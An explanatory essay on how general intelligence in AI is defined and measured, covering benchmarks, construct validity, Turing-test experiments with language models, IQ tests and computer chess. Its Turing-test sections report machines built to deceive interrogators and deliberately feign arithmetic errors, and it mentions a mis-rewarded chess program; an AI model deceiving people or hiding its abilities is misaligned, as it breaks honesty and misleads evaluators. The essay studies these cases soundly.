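# General intelligence as success across many environments: definitions, tests and the problem of narrow benchmarks

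## What it takes to define intelligence by a measurement

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of task, including kinds a system has never met. A program with narrow ability may play one board game superbly, or read handwritten digits almost without error, and be unable to do anything else. To tell whether machines are becoming more generally intelligent, researchers need a definition that leads to a measurement, but they have not agreed on one. Two definitions have been especially influential. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes it as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

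Either way, nobody can in practice test a machine on everything. A researcher tests it on some tasks and then draws a conclusion about all the rest. What must be true of a test before a high score on it supports a claim about general ability?

### Operational definitions

An operational definition specifies the measurement that determines whether, or how far, something has a property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) gives the example of the psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats and needed to control how hungry they were. He treated hunger as the time since an animal's last feeding because he wanted a quantity that another laboratory could measure with a clock, though he did not deny that hunger is a feeling.

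Problems arise when a measurement is treated as the meaning of a word. The physicist Percy Bridgman, whose writings gave rise to operationalism, wrote that a concept means nothing more than the operations that measure it. If that is right, and we measure hunger by hours since feeding, then hunger is hours since feeding. Nobody can sensibly ask whether the measure is a good one, because it is valid by definition. The psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that "intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests", which Legg and Hutter quote, defines intelligence in the same way. Some intelligence tests include remembering digits and doing sums, which are trivial for a computer. Under Boring's definition, someone would have no basis for objecting that a computer isn't intelligent merely because it is good at sums.

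Bridgman later admitted that he had gone too far, and psychologists came to treat operational definitions as provisional tools. On this looser reading, a measurement fixes part of how researchers use a word, and they can discard it if it fits badly with the rest of the word's meaning. An intelligence test can therefore be a bad one, which the stricter reading rules out.

One of Bridgman's stricter rules is still useful, though. People measure the length of a table with a ruler and the distance to the Moon by timing light. Bridgman thought these were, strictly, two concepts, and that scientists could use one name for both only if the two methods gave the same numbers wherever both could be applied. Similarly, if a test's scores mean something for schoolchildren, researchers still have to show that they mean the same thing for a computer program.

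### Agents, environments and rewards

Researchers describe success without tying it to a particular task, such as chess or arithmetic, by using the concepts of an agent and an environment. The agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is whatever responds to those actions with new observations and, in many accounts, a reward, which is a number indicating how well the agent is doing.

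A maze illustrates the loop. The agent stands at a junction, observes which sides have walls, and chooses an action, such as a step north. The maze returns a reward and a new observation, the walls around the next square, and this repeats until the agent is out. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards), the usual reward is minus one for every step before escape. An agent that escapes in twelve steps gets a total of minus twelve and one that takes forty gets minus forty, so the fastest agent collects the most reward.

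Legg and Hutter use numerical rewards instead of telling the agent to leave the maze, because a general scheme can't assume the agent understands language. Animal trainers reward dogs with food for the same reason. Rewards also let one agent face any number of different goals. The agent always tries to get as much reward as possible, but what earns reward differs between environments, and the agent may have to find that out for itself. Almost any game, puzzle or examination fits the scheme. A written exam question, for example, is an environment with a single turn, in which the question is the observation, the answer is the action and the mark is the reward.

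The drawback of this flexibility is that the reward defines the task, even if the designer chose the wrong reward. In Sutton and Barto's example, a chess program rewarded for taking the opponent's pieces may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Its high score would accurately measure how well it takes pieces, but the designer wanted it to win.

The designer also has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins. The textbook's rule is that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, so a robot's motors usually count as environment even though they are inside its body. A score therefore applies to the agent as defined by that boundary, and two testers who set the boundary differently may be scoring different things under the same name.

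The terms environment, task and benchmark are easy to confuse. The maze, with its walls and its way of responding to moves, is an environment. Getting out quickly is a task, and the same maze could have another task, such as visiting every dead end. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, the environment includes the rewards, so a new task in the same maze makes a new environment. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For example, a benchmark might give each system one attempt at each of a hundred mazes and score it by its average reward.

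Many benchmarks do not require an agent to act in an environment. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the classic kind as having four parts: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation data, a measure of error, and a public ranking. Developers can use the training data however they like, but the ranking depends on the evaluation data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds the element that matters most for general intelligence, the phenomenon, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure. In GSM8K, a benchmark for language models, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is whether the final answer matches exactly. Anyone can inspect the task and the scoring rule, but whether they capture mathematical reasoning is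 a further question.

### Skill, learning and generalisation

A program that leaves a maze by the shortest route every time may be following a list of turns its programmer typed in. If so, it will fail when somebody moves a wall into its path. A second program does badly on its first visit, improves on its second, and after a few more leaves as quickly as the first program. It can learn a different maze the same way, yet on the tenth visit to the original maze the two programs have identical scores.

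Skill is how well a system does at a task now, which differs from the ability to acquire skills. Legg and Hutter point out that this ability depends on the time allowed. A system that solves a hard problem at once may have met it before, and one that solves it eventually may merely have tried every possible answer. They place intelligence between these cases, in learning as quickly as the problem permits. They call most standard intelligence tests static, because the tests record what a person can already do with one-off problems. A dynamic test would give feedback after each attempt and measure the improvement. Examiners rarely give people such tests, partly because they take so much of the examiner's time, but a program can do the examiner's job when the test is for machines.

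According to Chollet, people treat skill as a sign of intelligence because in humans skill depends on a general ability to learn. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using the same ability they could have used to learn many other things. Skill at chess is therefore good evidence of that ability in a person, but a machine can acquire the skill in other ways. Its developers may have put their own understanding of the game into the program, or supplied far more practice than any human could get. Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill in these ways, and he concludes that skill at a particular task never demonstrates intelligence in a machine unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

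This strong conclusion rests partly on Chollet's premise that intelligence lies in the learning. He readily grants that someone who only wants the maze solved has no reason to care how the program came to solve it. But his narrower point doesn't depend on that definition. If two very different histories could have produced the same score, an observer can't tell from the score which one did.

What an observer can do is change the cases. Generalisation is success on cases that differ from those a system was built for or trained on, and "differ" covers a lot of ground. Chollet sorts it into degrees:

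- No generalisation. A program that works through every possible position in tic-tac-toe never meets anything new, so it has nothing to generalise to.
- Local generalisation. The cases are new but come from a familiar source, as when a program trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs sorts further photographs of cats and dogs.
- Broad generalisation. The system copes with a wide family of related situations, some of which its makers could not have foreseen. A household robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee would qualify.
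- Extreme generalisation. The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything before them. This is the degree Chollet identifies with general intelligence, and he limits it to the range of things humans deal with, since he doubts that ability at every conceivable task is a sensible goal.

A case may also be new to the system but not to its developers. Suppose a developer studies the hundred test mazes and notices that keeping one hand on the left-hand wall leads out of all of them. She builds this rule into her program, which then escapes from every maze without having encountered any of them before. Most of the credit is hers. Chollet therefore distinguishes generalisation to tasks that are new to the system from generalisation to tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. The second is much harder to test, because the tasks must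 be kept secret from people as well as from programs.

### From a score to a claim

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who first set out the idea, tied it to operational definitions. Testers need construct validation, they argued, whenever they read a score as a measure of some quality that they have *not* defined by the measurement. An intelligence test therefore needs construct validation only if "intelligence" means something more than the test score.

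A test of a property can leave out part of it, as a benchmark of flat mazes would if it were presented as a test of navigation. It can also measure things unrelated to the property. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of the language-model benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a particular format, so a model may lose marks for the format of a correct answer. A test with either fault can still be what psychologists call reliable, meaning that it gives the same score every time it is run.

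Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested notions, which had several possible meanings or no clear one. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. People outside the field mostly want to know whether a model can do mathematics, rather than how it does on one set of problems.

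A test is always a finite sample, so any conclusion beyond the scored items is an inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka break this inference into steps. The easiest step is from the scored items to other items from the same source. It is mostly statistics: the developers must not have used the test items to build the system, the items must be independent draws from one source, and there must be enough of them. Even this step is often handled loosely. In Bean and colleagues' review, only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The next step is to other benchmarks of the same general kind, and researchers have to test whether the results carry over. They did this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When one team rebuilt its test set by the original method, existing programs did roughly 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but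 their ranking stayed the same. The old scores were therefore decent evidence of how the programs ranked, but poor evidence of how good any of them was.

The last step, from a family of benchmarks to the ability itself, needs more data and also an argument that the tasks cover what we mean by the ability and that the scoring rule rewards real success. ImageNet's main rule counted a program as right if the correct label was among its five guesses. A program that labeled a photo of a miniature schnauzer "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would get full marks.

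A bigger test may not solve these problems. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the claim that all emeralds are green. It fits equally well the claim that all emeralds are "grue", where an emerald examined up to now counts as grue if it is green, and one first examined later counts only if it is blue. The first claim predicts that the next emerald will be green, and the second that it will be blue. Nobody seriously believes that emeralds are grue, but benchmark scores have rival explanations that should be taken seriously. A model that answers a thousand legal questions, each with the relevant text supplied, may be good at legal reasoning. It may instead be good at answering legal questions only when someone supplies the text, or at spotting patterns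 in questions from familiar sources. Ten thousand more questions of the same sort would make the score more precise but might still fit all three explanations. To tell them apart, a tester has to vary the conditions under which their predictions differ, for instance by making the model find the relevant law itself.

Researchers disagree about whether this is enough. Reynolds follows a tradition in which validity belongs to each conclusion drawn from a score, so a tester can check the step from old cases to new ones without first settling what "reasoning" is. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks this leaves the ability too vague. He wants researchers to begin with a nomological network, a theory of how the ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities such as memory, and then check whether scores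 on different tests correlate as the theory predicts. The psychologist Denny Borsboom has a stricter requirement, that the ability must exist inside the system and cause the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models at present, since work on their inner mechanisms has mostly explained fairly narrow behaviours.

Reynolds's approach looks sufficient for a plain prediction, such as how a system will do on next month's unfamiliar tasks. But calling a system intelligent implies more than a prediction, and on that point Freiesleben has the stronger argument. People who hear that a machine reasons well understand this as they would if it described a colleague, and assume that the machine also has the abilities that usually accompany good reasoning in humans. A tester would have to find out whether it does, which is one reason Freiesleben and Zezulka warn against simply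 giving language models the tests that psychologists designed for people.

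## Conversation and IQ tests as the first operational definitions

Researchers first tried to test machines for general intelligence by holding open conversations with them and by giving them the intelligence tests that psychologists had built for people. Both kinds of test look broad, and machines have now done well on both.

### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a paragraph and proposed a game instead. He wrote that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words, an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd.

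In Turing's game, three people communicate only by typed messages. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, for instance by lying about the length of his hair, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Most later researchers have simplified the game, now called the Turing test, so that a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

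Turing had the players type so that physical abilities wouldn't count, since he saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions. The interrogator can still ask about nearly anything people can discuss. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34957 and 70764, which the witness takes half a minute to answer and gets wrong by a hundred. The interrogator can also follow up, as an examiner does in an oral exam. In one imagined exchange, the interrogator suggests changing "a summer's day" in a sonnet to "a spring day", and the witness objects that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. A program with a stock of prepared answers would soon run out, because each question depends on the last reply. In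 terms of agents and environments, the interrogator is an environment that can set a new task at any moment.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. In 2014 the University of Reading used these figures to announce that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the test. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a misreading. *Who are you?* (2026) also notes that the figures are part of Turing's forecast, not his criterion for passing.

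Turing himself raised the lasting objection that the game tests resemblance to humans. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because of his slow arithmetic, and a machine that thinks quite differently from us might fail for a similar reason. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does pass. On this view, the game can provide evidence that a machine is intelligent but little evidence that it isn't.

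A second complaint is that the machine has to deceive, while the human witness only has to be honest. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, so its builders would improve its test results by hiding an ability. The original rules partly answer this complaint, because Turing compares the machine's success with that of the man in the first game, who is also lying. Most later versions have dropped that comparison.

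The game also provides little information about degrees of ability. Each interrogator gives a single verdict, and the average of many verdicts shows only how often people mistake the machine for a person. A machine that fools interrogators 25% of the time is not half as intelligent as one that fools them 50% of the time, and neither figure shows what the machine is bad at. Experimenters can recover some of this information by reading the transcripts and by varying the judges, the time limit and the machine's instructions.

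### Language models in the game

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, did much of that in experiments first released in 2025. Interrogators typed to two witnesses at once on a split screen, one a person and the other an AI system, and had to choose the human after at most five minutes. The players were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays research participants. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, for a total of 1,023 games.

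The researchers told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background, such as recent news. In some games they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. Later they ran 396 more games, each lasting fifteen minutes, with GPT-5 replacing GPT-4.5, which its maker had withdrawn. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the AI for the human. Guessing would give 50%.

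| AI witness | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

A machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance at identifying the human. All three models with the persona passed, and in the shorter games interrogators chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person it was compared with.

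Jones and Bergen infer that these models can imitate people in short conversations well enough to replace them unnoticed. They do not infer that the models are as intelligent as people, and suggest that the game tests humanlikeness, or how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. A machine can fit that idea better than an actual human, which would explain the 73%. The interrogators' behaviour supports this reading, since they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the more reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. Turing's game allows questions from almost any field, but interrogators now seldom ask ones that test intellect.

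The effect of the persona is even stronger evidence. It doubled GPT-4.5's result, although the model was the same. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of players, but nobody would conclude that the two are about equally intelligent. Jones and Bergen argue that the persona instructions don't invalidate the pass, because every program needs some instructions, and because a machine can't beat real people half the time by superficial tricks alone. That seems a sound defence of the claim that the models passed, but it doesn't show that the percentages measure intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires.

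Temtsin and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. They followed Turing's rules more closely, setting no time limit and using man-and-woman games as the standard of comparison, and ran 37 games of each type. All but one of the interrogators who faced GPT-4-Turbo identified it. Both findings can be right, because GPT-4-Turbo is an older model and was instructed to use formal language, almost the reverse of the slangy persona. The lack of a time limit may also have mattered, though tripling the time did not help Jones and Bergen's interrogators.

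Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the game in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models have seen far less Finnish text than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. To reduce their own influence on the result, they had the model write its own persona. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were too unsure to count. The model passed by the researchers' criterion, but with so few games, judges could still be moderately better than chance. In 23 exchanges the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right in only two. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game tests whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world, and that the result depends partly on what the judges believe machines can do.

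### Why a few subtests are enough for people

Intelligence tests have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, note that an examiner could type most IQ test questions to one of Turing's witnesses. The examiner then has to follow a fixed list however the witness answers, but gets a graded score over several kinds of problem.

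The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon produced the first widely used intelligence test in 1905, to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. They collected short tasks, such as repeating digits and naming objects, and later grouped them by the age at which most children could do them. A child who managed the tasks typical of ten-year-olds had a mental age of ten. The intelligence quotient, or IQ, was originally mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a twelve-year-old with a mental age of ten had an IQ of 83. Modern tests compare people with others of their own age and set the average at 100, so an IQ is still a position relative to other people.

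It isn't obvious that such an assortment of tasks measures any one thing. The British psychologist Charles Spearman had offered a reason in 1904, when he found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across a great variety of mental tests. They express it with correlations, numbers that run from 1, when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, through 0, when they have no linear relation, to −1, when one falls exactly as the other rises. Suppose that a thousand adults take four subtests, with these results (the figures are invented, but not unusual in size):

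| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Picture puzzles | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Picture puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |
| *Loading on g* | *0.8* | *0.7* | *0.6* | *0.5* |

Every correlation in the table is positive. Spearman explained this by proposing that each score has two ingredients, a general one common to all the tests and a specific one unique to each. He called the general ingredient g. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If the specific ingredients are unrelated to one another, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings, so we can calculate the loadings from the table. The square of vocabulary's loading is its correlation with arithmetic times its correlation with puzzles, divided by the correlation between arithmetic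 and puzzles. This is 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so vocabulary's loading is 0.8.

Using digit recall instead of puzzles gives 0.56 × 0.40 ÷ 0.35, which is 0.64 again. The agreement matters because a table with a more complicated structure would generally give different answers. Real data never agree perfectly, so statisticians choose the loadings that best fit the whole table.

In practice, a short test can stand in for a long one. In this table, the sum of a person's vocabulary and arithmetic scores, with both on the same scale, correlates at about 0.85 with g. Adding the other two subtests raises the correlation only to 0.87. If the same pattern holds for hundreds of other tests, a psychologist can use just two to make a good estimate of someone's average across all of them, though the estimate will be far off for some individuals.

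These correlations between test scores don't prove that the brain has a single general faculty. The psychologist Louis Thurstone thought of intelligence as several separate abilities, and Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that similar correlations would appear if each test drew on a different but overlapping selection of many small abilities. The shortcut works whichever explanation is right, as long as the correlations hold among the people who take the test.

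### Why the shortcut fails for machines

Now suppose the test-takers are a thousand programs, a quarter of them written for each of the four subtests. Every program gets full marks on its own subtest and nothing on the other three. The correlation between any two subtests becomes −0.33, and a program that scores high in arithmetic always fails vocabulary. The questions and scoring are the same, so the test has become misleading only because the population has changed.

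Sanghi and Dowe demonstrated the problem with a program of about 960 lines of Perl that looked for keywords. If a question contained "what" or "which" together with "number" or "sequence", for example, the program treated it as a series to continue and tried a few standard patterns, such as adding a fixed amount each time. For questions about missing parts of words, it went through a word list until something fitted. It could handle only these two kinds of question. Sanghi and Dowe had ideas for the others, including number grids, directions, codes and odd ones out, but no working code.

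The program averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, 108 on another, and 84, 60 and 59 on the remaining three. Its makers report that it struggled with general knowledge and language.

Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions into a form the program could read. Where they could not present a question at all, as with pictures, they gave the program the score that guessing would earn on average. This help makes the 96 generous, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. A person who scored over 100 on seven of Eysenck's eight tests, as the program did, could also follow a story or ask the way to the station, and the program could do neither. Its scores also varied widely between tests. Sanghi and Dowe remark that a score above 120 on one test and below 50 on another would be abnormal, and the program came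 fairly close to that spread.

An IQ test rests on the premise that abilities correlate in the population being tested, which its users rarely need to state. A century of data supports this premise for people, but testers can't assume it for machines, because developers can "buy" a single skill, as Chollet puts it. Sanghi and Dowe did so with little effort, by studying IQ tests and listing the common types of question. Abilities may well correlate across today's language models, as some researchers have found, but a tester has to establish this for the machines in question.

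New questions would solve part of this problem. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to have the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence* develop a unique set of tests for a computer, though he doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernandez Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the 2003 program had in effect already taken up the challenge. That isn't quite fair to Detterman, because a program that relied on a list of keywords would probably have failed on questions nobody had seen. Even so, a good result on his tests would have shown only that a machine could do those tests. Inferring that it could do other tasks would still require correlations between test scores and performance on those tasks.

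### The case for using the tests anyway

Some researchers wanted AI to aim at psychologists' tests even though they knew that machines could pass narrow tests with narrow methods. Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, call this programme psychometric AI, after psychometrics, the measurement of psychological properties. They define it as building systems that do at least solidly on *all* established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability. These go well beyond IQ tests to include tests of mechanical skill and creativity, such as one in which people think of unusual uses for tin cans.

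Because this definition covers all the tests, nobody needs to infer a machine's results on some from its results on others, so the premise about correlations is unnecessary. Bringsjord's *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011) traces the idea to the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who in 1973 proposed building a single program for many small tasks and suggested a standard intelligence test as a source of them. One such test, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, has a section that a program that only spots patterns in shapes or numbers would fail, because the examiner asks things like why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic.

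Bringsjord and Schimanski also argued on practical grounds that Turing's game was too hard to guide anyone's work in 2003. At a conference on the game three years earlier, they write, no system had conversed better than a toddler. Separate subtests gave engineers goals they could reach one at a time. Because psychologists had validated the tests, a machine that passed them would probably be capable of much else.

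That last step again relies on the premise that the test-taker is human. Psychologists validated the tests on people, in whom passing them goes with other abilities. But the researchers' own robot, PERI, could solve any puzzle of the type in the Wechsler scale's block-design section, working out the arrangement in under a second and then assembling the blocks with its gripper. This did not enable it to do the section in which people put jumbled pictures in order to tell a story. For that, the team turned to earlier research on generating stories.

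A team that continued in this way might eventually build a separate solver for every subtest. The collection would meet the definition of psychometric AI but not Newell's description, which requires a single system that also takes in the instructions for each task, as a person taking a test does.

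## Chess and the step from one skill to general ability

A team that builds a separate solver for every subtest has to work through a long list of tasks. Many of AI's founders hoped that a single task would do, provided it was so demanding that only a generally intelligent system could do it well, and they usually chose chess. Put baldly, the argument runs:

1. People need general intelligence to play chess well.
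2. This machine plays chess well.
3. So this machine has general intelligence.

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. This settled the second step of the argument, that a machine can play chess well, yet many observers refused to conclude that the machine was generally intelligent. The first step is about people, while the conclusion is about a machine. The argument works only if anything that plays chess well must be generally intelligent, and Deep Blue was the best evidence against that because it could do nothing else.

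### What the founders claimed

The mathematician Claude Shannon came close to making this argument in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He wrote that people generally think skilful chess requires thinking, so a successful program would force us either to admit that machines might think or to narrow our concept of thinking. He left open which we should do. He also hoped that work on chess would act as a "wedge" for other problems, such as translating languages, routing telephone calls and orchestrating a melody. That hope is about methods, so a machine that only plays chess could still fulfil it.

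Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, said in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". But the historian Nathan Ensmenger points out in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) that Newell and Simon valued computer chess as a way to simulate human thought, and insisted that the program should make good moves for the right reasons. A machine that won by some other means would not have met their condition.

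The choice of chess also reflected what these researchers admired. The Computer History Museum traces it to a Western philosophical tradition that ranked logic and mathematics above bodily, emotional and social abilities. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's even suggested computer chess as a general measure of how far AI still was from its goals, which makes a chess rating an operational definition of progress in the whole field.

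### How Deep Blue won

Shannon had described the basic design. In principle, a computer could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

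The computer therefore looks only a few moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are, using a formula called the evaluation function. In Shannon's example, each side gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It loses half a point for each of several kinds of weak pawn and gains a tenth of a point for every legal move it has. The king is worth 200, more than everything else together, so the program will never trade it away. The score is White's total minus Black's.

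The program chooses its move on the assumption that the opponent will always make the best reply. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores all nine resulting positions. Since Black will pick the reply that leaves White worst off, each of White's moves is worth only the lowest of its three scores. In Shannon's example those lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. This procedure, called minimax, extends to any number of moves. Later programmers added a shortcut called alpha–beta pruning. Once the program has found that the first move guarantees +1 and that one reply to the second move leads to −7, it can skip the other replies to the second move.

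Shannon thought that a machine that examined every line to a fixed depth would be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move on a machine that made a million a second. He preferred a selective program that, like a good human player, would follow only the promising lines. He underestimated how fast hardware would become. Deep Blue had 480 chess chips that generated moves and scored positions, and Ensmenger reports that they evaluated 200 million positions a second. At that speed, Shannon's billion evaluations would take five seconds. Deep Blue typically looked six to eight moves ahead.

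Deep Blue also had a far richer evaluation function than Shannon's. IBM's engineers, with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, chose thousands of features of a position and set most of their weights by hand. Kasparov resigned the sixth game after 19 moves, and Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½.

Almost nothing in Deep Blue was useful for other tasks. Its chips generated only chess moves, so it couldn't have played a legal game of draughts. The weights in its evaluation function described rooks, pawns and exposed kings. Minimax was the most general part, and programmers use it for similar games, but it depends on several conditions that chess meets: the program knows the rules exactly, both players see everything, nothing depends on chance, and there aren't too many moves to consider. Ordinary problems seldom meet all these conditions. Even Go fails the last one, and in 2011 Ensmenger reported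 that the best Go programs still played only like advanced amateurs.

### What chess skill shows in people

The first step of the argument is weaker than it sounds, even for people. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. In the first, chess players' overall cognitive ability was half a standard deviation above that of non-players, equivalent to 7 or 8 points on the IQ scale. The two groups still overlap a great deal. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen player will outscore a randomly chosen non-player about 64% of the time.

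The other meta-analysis, by Burgoyne and colleagues (2016), compared chess players with one another. Stronger players tended to do better in four areas: solving new problems, mental speed, short-term memory, and the use of acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. The correlations averaged about 0.24, so each ability accounted for only about 6% of the variation in chess skill on average. The link with solving new problems was weaker among ranked players than among unranked ones, perhaps partly because ranked players differ less from one another. Studies comparing players with non-players on particular abilities are also inconsistent. *The effect of chess on cognition* cites some in which players had better planning or working memory, and others that found no difference or the reverse.

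These correlations also do not show that learning chess makes anyone more intelligent. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* points out that people with greater cognitive ability may simply be more likely to take up the game and excel at it.

A person's skill at chess is modest evidence of their other abilities. Chollet points out that a human player must have learned the game, but this is equally true of a mediocre player and doesn't carry over to machines.

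Humans also choose their moves differently. Shannon describes an experiment in which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud about a position. One master considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions in all, fewer than Deep Blue examined in a millionth of a second. He needed so few because he recognised familiar patterns and knew which lines to ignore. Deep Blue's victory is not evidence that it had whatever general abilities this requires.

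### How chess became a sport

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended spending expensive computer time on chess by calling it the drosophila of AI. Geneticists study drosophila, a fruit fly, to learn about heredity in general because it is cheap to breed and reproduces quickly. Ensmenger argues that chess influenced what AI researchers studied, just as a laboratory animal influences what scientists study.

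Chess appealed to AI researchers partly because it was convenient. Players already had an exact notation, many recorded games, and a system of tournaments. They also had a rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which converts results into a number. Few other parts of AI had such a clear measure of progress. If two players' ratings are *R* and *S*, the first player should average 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*S* − *R*)/400</sup>) points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Equal players should each average 0.5, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should average about 0.91.

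Minimax programs also improved whenever computers got faster, so chess researchers could show better results almost every year. Such regular progress was valuable in the 1970s, when a critical British report led to cuts in funding for AI. Newspapers covered matches between American and Soviet programs as part of the Cold War. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion.

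These incentives all rewarded winning, whether or not the winning program improved anyone's understanding of thought. After Chess 4.0, which used minimax with alpha–beta pruning, won the main American computer championship in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned the selective approach that Shannon had preferred. John McCarthy, a founder of both AI and computer chess, criticized the result after Deep Blue's victory by comparing the field to a version of genetics in which researchers had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. They would have learned some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

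Ensmenger concludes that chess drew researchers away from more general ideas and produced little fundamental theory. The historical record supports his account of what the prizes rewarded. It is harder to know what the same researchers would have achieved without chess, because most of the other areas of AI he compares it with were progressing more slowly.

### The AI effect

Many AI researchers felt that critics had denied them credit for a success. In her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something that seemed to take intelligence, critics replied that it wasn't really thinking. This pattern is called the AI effect. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, and by then many people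 no longer regarded the achievement as a sign of intelligence.

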